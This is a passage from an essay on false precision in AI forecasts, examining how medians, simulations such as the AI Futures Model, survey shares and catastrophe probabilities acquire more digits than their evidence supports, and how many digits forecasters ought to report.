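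The 1 is there because Ann's range has ended. Setting the expression equal to one half gives *x* = 2029.714, or 18 September 2029, even though all three people thought only in whole years.

If Carla moves her rough range one year later, to 2030–2040, the combined median shifts by three and a half months, to 1 January 2030. With many more forecasters, each person has less influence, but the published day can still move when people join, when they update their forecasts, or when older forecasts are given less weight.

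Metaculus's median moved 205 days later between the first two readings and 287 days later between the second and third. That is a total of about 16 months over a period of about 11 months, so the expected arrival was further away at the third reading than at the first. Each shift was more than 200 times the one-day step in which the site states its answer. Even the year changed, because the first two medians fell in 2027 and the third did not. These shifts don't prove that the earlier medians were poor, since forecasters should change their minds when they learn something.

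Combining guesses can improve accuracy because individual errors partly cancel, which is a reason to take the median seriously as a rough date. But the day of the month comes from the arithmetic, and would appear even if the crowd were poorly informed.

### Simulating a date from judged inputs

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and rapidly become superhuman. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind it, supported the scenario with a simulation of when key milestones would arrive. The group has since replaced that simulation with the AI Futures Model, which works on the same principle. It calculates the date of a milestone from estimates of present capability and the rate of progress, and a judgment about how much capability the milestone requires. Because these inputs are uncertain, the model repeats the calculation with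 many different values and produces a distribution of dates.

One milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median for it had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had changed two of his own estimates. He cut the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, partly because new data pointed to faster growth. He also cut the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at 80 percent reliability, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

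A much simpler model than theirs shows the effect of such changes. Suppose the 80 percent horizon is one hour today, close to METR's value for Opus 4.6, and a working year is 2,000 hours. The number of doublings needed is the base-2 logarithm of the required horizon in hours, and the wait is that number times the doubling time.

| Required horizon | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months |
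|---|---|---|
| Three working years | 69.0 months | 50.2 months |
| One working year | 60.3 months | 43.9 months |

All four results have three significant figures, though every input was a judgment or a rough measurement. The extra digits come from doing exact arithmetic on those inputs. A reader can't tell from "43.9 months" that somebody reconsidered the requirement after being impressed by a new model.

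The table assumes that every doubling takes equally long. Some forecasters expect doublings to speed up, reasoning that a sufficiently general AI could handle tasks of any length and so have an infinite horizon. The 43.9 months become about 27 if each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, and about 74 if each takes 10 percent more. There is little data to show which is more likely. According to METR's January note, changing the corresponding setting in the AI Futures Model can by itself move the date of the first Automated Coder between 2028 and 2050.

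In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), who built the model, said in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They didn't know what horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and people disagreed strongly about how far growth would accelerate. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. They still have to judge how large a speed-up corresponds to full automation, instead of judging what horizon is needed, and the speed-up is hard to measure too.

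By November they had changed their forecasts again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from a METR estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with "perhaps ≈80%" of the acceleration due to AI. They concluded that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7.

Even with only two significant figures, the factor of 1.7 implies a range of just 1.65 to 1.75. It matches the result if AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling on a logarithmic scale, which is 2^0.8, or 1.74. But METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. The same calculation turns those limits into 1.2 and 2.4, even if the 80 percent is exactly right.

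Lifland and colleagues then used several methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive, which is roughly when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Method | Median or predicted date |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7 speed-up | February 2027 |
| Extrapolating AI's skill at choosing research directions | July or September 2027 |
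| Extrapolating Anthropic's figures on automated work | late 2027 |
| Extrapolating the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |

The methods share much of their evidence and come from the same people in the same month, yet their results differ by well over a year. The uncertainty is at least that large, since the methods could all be wrong in the same direction. The group's earlier forecasts are also a reason for caution, because less than three months before, even its most aggressive model-based forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November.

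The forecasters' conclusion is less precise than any of the model outputs. After weighing everything, they all think the Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows development. They put the chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent. The simulations inform these judgments, but the forecasters decide how much to trust each one.

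Even when grading past predictions, the group had to choose how to combine its numbers. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared actual progress in 2025 with the pace in the scenario. Averaging by category of prediction gave 58 to 66 percent of that pace, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. They thought the first approach was better and reported "roughly 65%". By July, new data had moved their preliminary estimate to about 75 percent.

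### Counting researchers who are worried

Some of the most quoted percentages about AI risk are shares of survey respondents, not probabilities that something will happen. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

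The 37.8 percent is a share of researchers, and someone who said 10 percent counts the same as someone who said 90 percent. If 37.8 percent of researchers had said exactly 10 percent and everyone else had said zero, the average probability of catastrophe would have been under 4 percent.

The digits of a share come from division. With 2,778 respondents, one person is worth 0.036 percentage points, so the difference between 37.8 and 37.9 percent is about three people. As a description of those who answered, 37.8 percent is therefore perfectly meaningful. As an estimate of what AI researchers in general think, it has a sampling error. For a random sample, the 95 percent margin is

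1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = 1.96 × √(0.378 × 0.622 / 2,778) = 0.018

The margin is 1.8 percentage points either way, which gives a range of 36.0 to 39.6 percent. It is larger for any question that only some respondents answered, and would be 3.6 points with a quarter of the sample.

"37.8 percent" implies an interval a tenth of a point wide, but the sampling interval is 3.6 points wide. "38 percent" is still too precise, though not by much. "40 percent", understood as 35 to 45, covers the whole sampling interval. The survey share is therefore the best supported figure so far, with about one and a half justified digits.

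However, the formula's assumption of random sampling is generous. Only around 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part, and those who worry about AI may have been more or less willing than others to reply. The formula can't account for this possible bias, and a larger sample with the same problem wouldn't correct it. Answers to the differently worded questions also differed by 13.6 points, more than seven times the sampling margin, so the wording affected the result far more than chance differences in who answered.

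### Probabilities of catastrophe

Individuals who estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe usually give a round number. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century at one in ten. In 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent.

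Even people who calculate their forecasts tend to round them. In a 2021 report on power-seeking AI, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith split the risk of catastrophe by 2070 into six steps, each conditional on the ones before, and gave them probabilities of 65, 80, 40, 65, 40 and 95 percent. Their product is 5.14 percent, which Carlsmith reported as about 5 percent. Rounding was sensible because changing just one of the 40s to 50 would raise the product to 6.4 percent.

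Group forecasts have more digits. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts estimated various risks to humanity and tried to persuade one another. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, and the AI experts' was 3 percent. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity was 2.13 percent, and the AI experts' was 12 percent.

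A group's median can be precise even if no member's forecast was. When the number of forecasts is even, the median is usually the average of the middle two. If these were 0.25 and 0.5 percent, the median would be 0.375, which rounds to 0.38. This particular figure may have arisen differently, since one forecaster could have typed 0.38, but either way the digits aren't evidence that the group could distinguish 0.38 from 0.37.

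Averaging creates digits even more easily. In the 2023 survey, researchers' estimates of the chance of AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment within 100 years had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 14.4 percent. The median is round because many researchers chose round numbers and one of those was in the middle. The mean is almost three times as high because a minority gave very large probabilities.

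A group's size limits how precisely its median can represent similar people. If all 89 superforecasters answered, a 95 percent interval for the median would run from roughly the 35th lowest answer to the 55th. If those answers were 0.1 and 1 percent, for example, the top of the interval would be ten times the bottom. The interval reflects only chance in who took part, not whether superforecasters as a group are right about extinction.

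Still, rounding 0.38 percent to zero would hide the size of the risk, while "0.4 percent" keeps it with one significant figure. People may take a decimal point as a sign of precision, but here the zero and the point are there mostly because the number is small.

A later panel also gave a mix of precise and round figures. In 2024, the Forecasting Research Institute reported on 22 people it had brought together because they disagreed about AI risk. The worried participants put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptics put it at 0.12 percent. The skeptics' figure has an extra significant digit, but there is no reason to think they had measured anything more finely. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 160, and weeks of discussion had barely narrowed the gap.

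## Do the extra digits mislead readers of AI forecasts?

The digits in "320 minutes" or "23 August 2028" mislead readers only if readers take them as a sign that someone knew the answer that precisely. A limited search found no experiment that tested this directly by showing people the same AI forecast with more or fewer digits and asking how much they believed it. Any answer therefore has to be inferred from research on prices, delivery times and medical risks.

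The closest experiment varied the date of a forecast instead of its precision. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran it with 2,440 American adults. They told participants that "transformative AI" would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and gave a control group no date. Shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about losing jobs or more supportive of policies such as a universal basic income. Taken together, the three forecasts raised concern about unemployment but not support for any policy.

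Of the three years, only 2026 isn't round, but it was also by far the closest to the March 2024 survey, so even a strong reaction to it wouldn't have shown whether the digits mattered. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because it seemed more credible than a warning of imminent disruption. Menon and Zhang didn't test that explanation. If it is right, people judge an AI forecast first by whether the claim is plausible, and adding a day and a month is unlikely to persuade someone who finds 2027 absurd.

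### Which readers are at risk?

In the bargaining experiments, amateurs were willing to pay more with each extra digit in the price, while professionals reacted badly to the most precise prices. Both amateurs and professionals read AI forecasts. Someone who uses Metaculus will recognize "23 August 2028" as the output of an averaging formula, but a newspaper reader may think the forecasters had some reason to prefer August.

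People who know little about AI risk also seem to change their views more easily. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a 2026 survey of 89 people who attended a talk and a two-sided conversation at Harvard. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI developed unimpeded rose from 50 to 70 percent, and those who had known less about the subject tended to shift further (a correlation of −0.38). The 111 AI experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) did not significantly change their views after a short reading. The comparison is rough, since a live event is a much stronger intervention than a short reading, and neither study tested how the precision of a forecast affects readers. But if extra digits do make AI forecasts more credible, the effect could be larger among laypeople.

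Precise numbers may add less credibility to AI forecasts than forecasters imagine. In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, the argument from expert opinion did worse than any other at raising people's estimates of AI risk. If real expertise persuades few people about AI risk, a precise number that makes a forecaster seem expert can't persuade many either.

A lay reader might well trust a timeline of "320 minutes" more than one of "about 5 hours", but there is little reason to expect the same reader to trust a catastrophe estimate of "0.38 percent" more than one of "0.4 percent". Timelines come in minutes, days and dates, which resemble the prices and durations that people have treated as more reliable when they were more precise. Catastrophe estimates are small percentages, and the mock cancer calculator became slightly less believable when it added decimals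 to a small percentage.

Distrust should weaken the effect for both. In Zhang and Schwarz's blackout study, the choice of unit made no difference when the power company had a record of dishonesty. Readers may be similarly suspicious of a company that sells AI when it predicts rapid progress. They may read more into the digits of a nonprofit such as METR, which has less obvious reason to exaggerate. Catastrophe estimates attract suspicion for a different reason. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that stating a high probability of doom has become a way to show commitment to the AI safety community. A reader who agrees will discount the entire estimate, not just its extra digits.

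The influence of extra digits also depends on whether people know that nobody chose them. In Zhang and Schwarz's research, a precise price had no extra influence when a computer had calculated it. Metaculus's exact day might likewise lose its influence on readers who knew where it came from, but those who see only the date can't know that.

People who read timelines will at least see some outcomes, though they can easily mistake a median date for a deadline. If 23 August 2028 passes without the predicted system, the forecast may still have been reasonable, because half of its probability was on later dates. Readers can learn more from seeing the median move by months between visits to the forecast. They get no such correction for a figure such as 0.38 percent, because the estimate can stay the same for decades without any event contradicting it.

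### The model behind *AI 2027*

In the price experiments, giving a reason made very precise figures more acceptable, even when the reason didn't explain the digits. *AI 2027* offered far more explanation than a sentence, with five research appendices and the code for its simulations. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, titotal (2025), a computational physicist writing under a pseudonym, examined the forecast of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is an AI that does an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. titotal worries that a casual reader will see the data and graphs and assume that the results are rigorous extrapolations from evidence.

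One of titotal's main objections concerns a curve to which the forecasters gave roughly 40 percent of their probability. On this curve, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes *T* months, the time needed for infinitely many doublings is

*T* + 0.9*T* + 0.81*T* + … = *T* / (1 − 0.9) = 10*T*

With the model's central value of 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whatever its starting value. When a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the median arrival date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still in mid-2026. The original model also held the 10 percent fixed in every run, so its published ranges left out the uncertainty about one of its most influential numbers.

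The write-up of the forecast's second method, which its makers preferred, showed a curve fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. The fit implied that AI would match the best human score between early 2026 and early 2027. The simulation instead used dates that the forecasters had estimated themselves, and Eli Lifland's range ran from September 2025 to January 2031. Lifland told titotal that the fit had "informed" these estimates, but someone who saw the curve could easily think it had produced the forecast.

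titotal then drew six curves that all arguably fit METR's data, provided one accepts a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. The table gives the date at which each reaches the horizon that two of the forecasters thought a superhuman coder would need, at 80 percent reliability.

| Assumption about growth | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years (Lifland's threshold) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20 percent less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
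| The other forecaster's median settings | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The fast growth of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run trend continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off | never | never |

titotal endorses none of these and doesn't consider them equally likely. The first two now look too fast, since even in November 2026 the best models were finishing tasks of about a work week. The other four still run from 2027 to never. With that much depending on the choice of curve, a forecast that names a month is no more informative than one that names a year.

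Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They accepted several criticisms and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes, including a widely shared graph that didn't match a typical run of the model. But they maintained that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, and that their model was, "unfortunately", the best available. Lifland defended publishing it by arguing that forecasters have hardly any data on some important influences on AI progress, so they have to estimate them by judgment or leave them out. An explicit model at least lets other people see and dispute those judgments.

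titotal's critique is good evidence for that last point. Nobody could have discovered the fixed 10 percent in a bare statement that superhuman coders might arrive in 2027. But this kind of openness mainly helps people who are willing to read the code, and they were the least likely to be misled to begin with.

Lifland conceded that the write-up had not stated prominently enough how much depended on judgment, and that it could have misled some people. He hesitated to add a warning because he thought readers outside his community might then dismiss the model as useless. But he pointed out that the page showed forecasts from three people or groups side by side, with medians from 2027 to 2032. Showing the three forecasts together may have been the better warning, because readers can see from the different answers that the method doesn't settle the question.

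For timelines, the reasons given for a forecast probably mislead people more than its digits do. *AI 2027* gave only a year as its headline claim, but its graphs and simulations made that year look well supported. Catastrophe estimates usually have less modeling behind them. The 2022 forecasting tournament published its participants' reasoning at length, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that it mostly lacked quantitative models, especially on how likely powerful AI is to turn out badly. That reasoning could not justify a second significant figure, but readers may accept one because it comes from a "superforecaster".

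### Can a good record justify a figure for extinction?

Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster can persuade a skeptic in three ways. She can point to similar past events, as an insurer does with car accidents. She can rely on a well-tested theory, as astronomers partly do when they use thousands of small asteroid impacts to estimate how often large ones happen. Or she can point to her own forecasting record.

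The first two are hard to use for extinction caused by AI. No past event resembles it closely. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal notes that a trend fitted to deaths caused by AI so far would probably give a tiny risk of extinction, but it would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people fear.

The best evidence for precise figures comes from forecasters' records. In the Good Judgment Project, rounding reduced accuracy most for superforecasters' most extreme probabilities, though the questions were short-range. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong*, an essay against probabilities of doom, argues that a superforecaster's 17 percent is useful because she has said 17 percent about many other things, and roughly 17 percent of them happened. She has no such record for events like human extinction. The tournament is therefore evidence that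 small probabilities can contain real information, but not that 0.38 percent does.

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that a forecaster's record could never reveal whether they exaggerate small risks. They imagine two forecasters answering questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. One always gives the true probability, and the other does too, except that she says 1 percent whenever the true probability is lower. Each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, for the first to have a 95 percent chance of scoring better.

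Those totals are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, and luck in the questions swamps the small difference in skill. The comparison is much easier if they answer the same ones. Suppose every question concerns an event with a true chance between 0 and *ε*, where *ε* is the 1 percent floor. The accurate forecaster's average advantage per question is then about *ε*/4 under the logarithmic score, and the standard deviation of the difference is about √*ε*/2. The number of questions needed is roughly

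(1.645 × (√*ε*/2) / (*ε*/4))² = 10.8/*ε* ≈ 1,100

In Narayanan and Kapoor's setup, only one question in a hundred is about an event that unlikely, so the total would be about 110,000 questions. The Brier score gives a similar answer. A patient organization could find out who exaggerates small risks by asking forecasters about a thousand unlikely events, of which five or so would happen. The test wouldn't distinguish a forecast of 0.38 percent from one of 0.4 percent. The organization would also have to assume that skill at forecasting coups or epidemics carries over to extinction, and Narayanan and Kapoor's stronger objection is to that assumption.

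Cosmos Institute makes a broader claim, that no outcome could show a probability of doom to be wrong. This is nearly true of small probabilities but less true of large ones. If humanity survives to 2100, the logarithmic penalty is 0.004 for a forecast of 0.38 percent (the superforecasters' median), 0.03 for 3 percent (the AI experts' median) and 3.0 for 95 percent. Survival would count heavily against the 95 percent forecast but barely distinguish between the other two.

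Despite these difficulties, Hickman (2024) defends assigning probabilities to rare and unprecedented events. *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* argues that such estimates can help policymakers, and Hickman discloses in it that she works for Metaculus. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay also pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident in their view that restricting AI is unnecessary.

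Replacing numbers with words wouldn't stop readers from misunderstanding AI forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent, which bewildered experts. They take this as evidence that people interpret the same number very differently. But if Khan had said only that she was optimistic, nobody would have known that she meant a 15 percent chance of doom.

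The digits may influence other forecasters more than the public. Because nobody can score a forecast of extinction, the 2022 tournament rewarded participants for predicting one another's estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that participants in future tournaments of this kind will start from the published 2022 medians and adjust only a little. If the anchor precision effect applies to them, they will adjust less from 0.38 than they would have from 0.4, and their forecasts will seem to confirm a number they partly copied. Nobody has tested this, and experienced forecasters may discount the second digit.

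### One probability or several?

Some critics object to giving any single probability, even a round one, when the evidence is this thin. Suppose a forecaster is choosing a median for one input to a timeline model. Both 40 and 50 seem about right to her, and she can't give a reason to prefer either. On this view, she should run the model with both and report the range of results rather than compromise on 45.

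That differs from reporting a wide spread of possible dates. A wide spread still has one exact median, and the critics argue that her evidence doesn't determine what that median should be. She can still rule some values out. One advocate of this approach thinks AI is progressing too quickly for 2060 to be a reasonable median for human-level AI, but sees no basis for choosing between values that are close together.

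The usual objection to giving a range is that people have to act. If a safety rule is worth its cost only when the chance of catastrophe is above 1 percent, a forecaster who says 0.38 percent has in effect advised against the rule, while one who says "somewhere between 0.1 and 3 percent" has given no advice. The official who must decide may then quietly pick a number herself, probably with less thought than the forecaster would have given it.

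The critics can answer that the second forecaster described the situation correctly, while the first gave a figure nobody could justify. Officials can also act without a number. Cosmos Institute gives the example of governments funding pandemic preparedness without an agreed probability of the next pandemic. Institutions can spread money over several approaches, start with cheap measures that are easy to reverse, and ask for results before spending more.

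The case for ranges is persuasive when two reasonable inputs lead to different decisions, and less so when they lead to the same one. But a range can also be too precise. Its ends are judgments too, so a forecaster who reports "0.13 to 2.9 percent" has made two overly precise claims instead of one.

An average can also hide how much a forecast varies with its inputs. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, calculates a 1.6 percent risk of catastrophe from out-of-control AI, but warns that such averages mislead when the inputs are uncertain by several orders of magnitude, and prefers to show the whole distribution. For example, if a model gives 0.1 percent with one plausible set of inputs and 3.1 percent with another, the average is 1.6 percent, which neither set gives.

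### How many digits should a forecaster report?

The forecaster who couldn't decide between 31.5 and 30 percent was betting on whether a randomly chosen participant at an event could name seven species of dinosaur. He put the chance at 30 percent in ordinary circumstances. He also allowed a 5 percent chance of something odd, such as another participant teaching everyone the names, in which case it would be 60 percent. His estimate was therefore

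0.95 × 0.30 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.315

He would have bought the bet at any price below 31 and sold it at any price above 32, but he felt obliged to bid 30 because 31.5 would have made him sound more confident than he was.

How precisely a forecaster should state a number depends on who will use it. In a betting market, he loses money by rounding, and other traders treat his bid as a price, not a claim to expertise. He should also keep the extra digits if someone will score the forecast or use it in another calculation. In conversation, he can say "about 30 percent", which changes the figure by only a point and a half, a difference few listeners would act on. The "about" is worth keeping because people often hear a plain round number as exact, and in Beltrama and colleagues' experiments, speakers who used it seemed only slightly less competent.

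Neither version shows how much evidence he had. A forecast of 37 percent could be based on 300 similar bills or on a hunch. To show the difference, he would have to state what the number is based on and how easily new evidence would change it.

Published AI forecasts usually have room for both a headline and a table, so the forecaster doesn't need to use one number for every purpose. The examples below round the figure most people will remember and also give the exact one for readers who need it.

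| Published figure | Possible headline | What to keep beside it |
|---|---|---|
| 320 minutes | about 5 hours | the exact estimate and METR's interval of 170 to 729 minutes |
| 88.6 days | about three months | the slower doubling times measured from 2019 and 2023 |
| 23 August 2028 | around 2028 | the spread of individual forecasts and the earlier medians |
| 37.8 percent | nearly four in ten of those who replied | the wording of the question and the response rate |
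| 0.38 percent | about 0.4 percent, or 4 in 1,000 | the middle half of answers, from almost zero to 1 percent |

"About 5 hours" is a better headline than "320 minutes" because METR's interval is far too wide to distinguish the two. Someone extrapolating from the figure should still use 320. Starting from 300 would delay every later milestone by log₂(320/300), or 0.09 of a doubling, which is 8 days if the horizon doubles every 88.6 days. That error is trivial next to the other uncertainties, but it is easy to avoid because the exact figure is in the table.

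The forecaster should also say plainly what produced the digits, for example "this date is the median of several hundred rough guesses" or "we chose this input by judgment". If precise numbers impress people because they suggest fine-grained knowledge, such a statement removes that suggestion. The forecaster should also define the event being forecast, since the definition can matter more than a percentage point of probability. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Metaculus question on which forecasters gave a 96 percent chance that machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040. They agreed with the figure but thought it meant little for policy, because the question defined parity by performance on exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

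Small probabilities need a different rule, because rounding to a whole percent can change them severalfold. Rounding 0.38 percent down to 0 would suggest that the superforecasters thought extinction impossible. Rounding it up to 1 would shrink the gap between the superforecasters and the AI experts from a factor of eight to a factor of three. In a world of about 8 billion people, a 0.38 percent chance of extinction amounts to 30 million expected deaths, compared with 80 million at 1 percent and none at zero.

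Rounding to one significant figure avoids this, since at 0.4 percent the expected deaths come to 32 million. The same rule works for probabilities near 100 percent if the forecaster states the chance that the event won't happen. For example, a 99.62 percent chance that humanity survives becomes a 0.4 percent chance that it doesn't.
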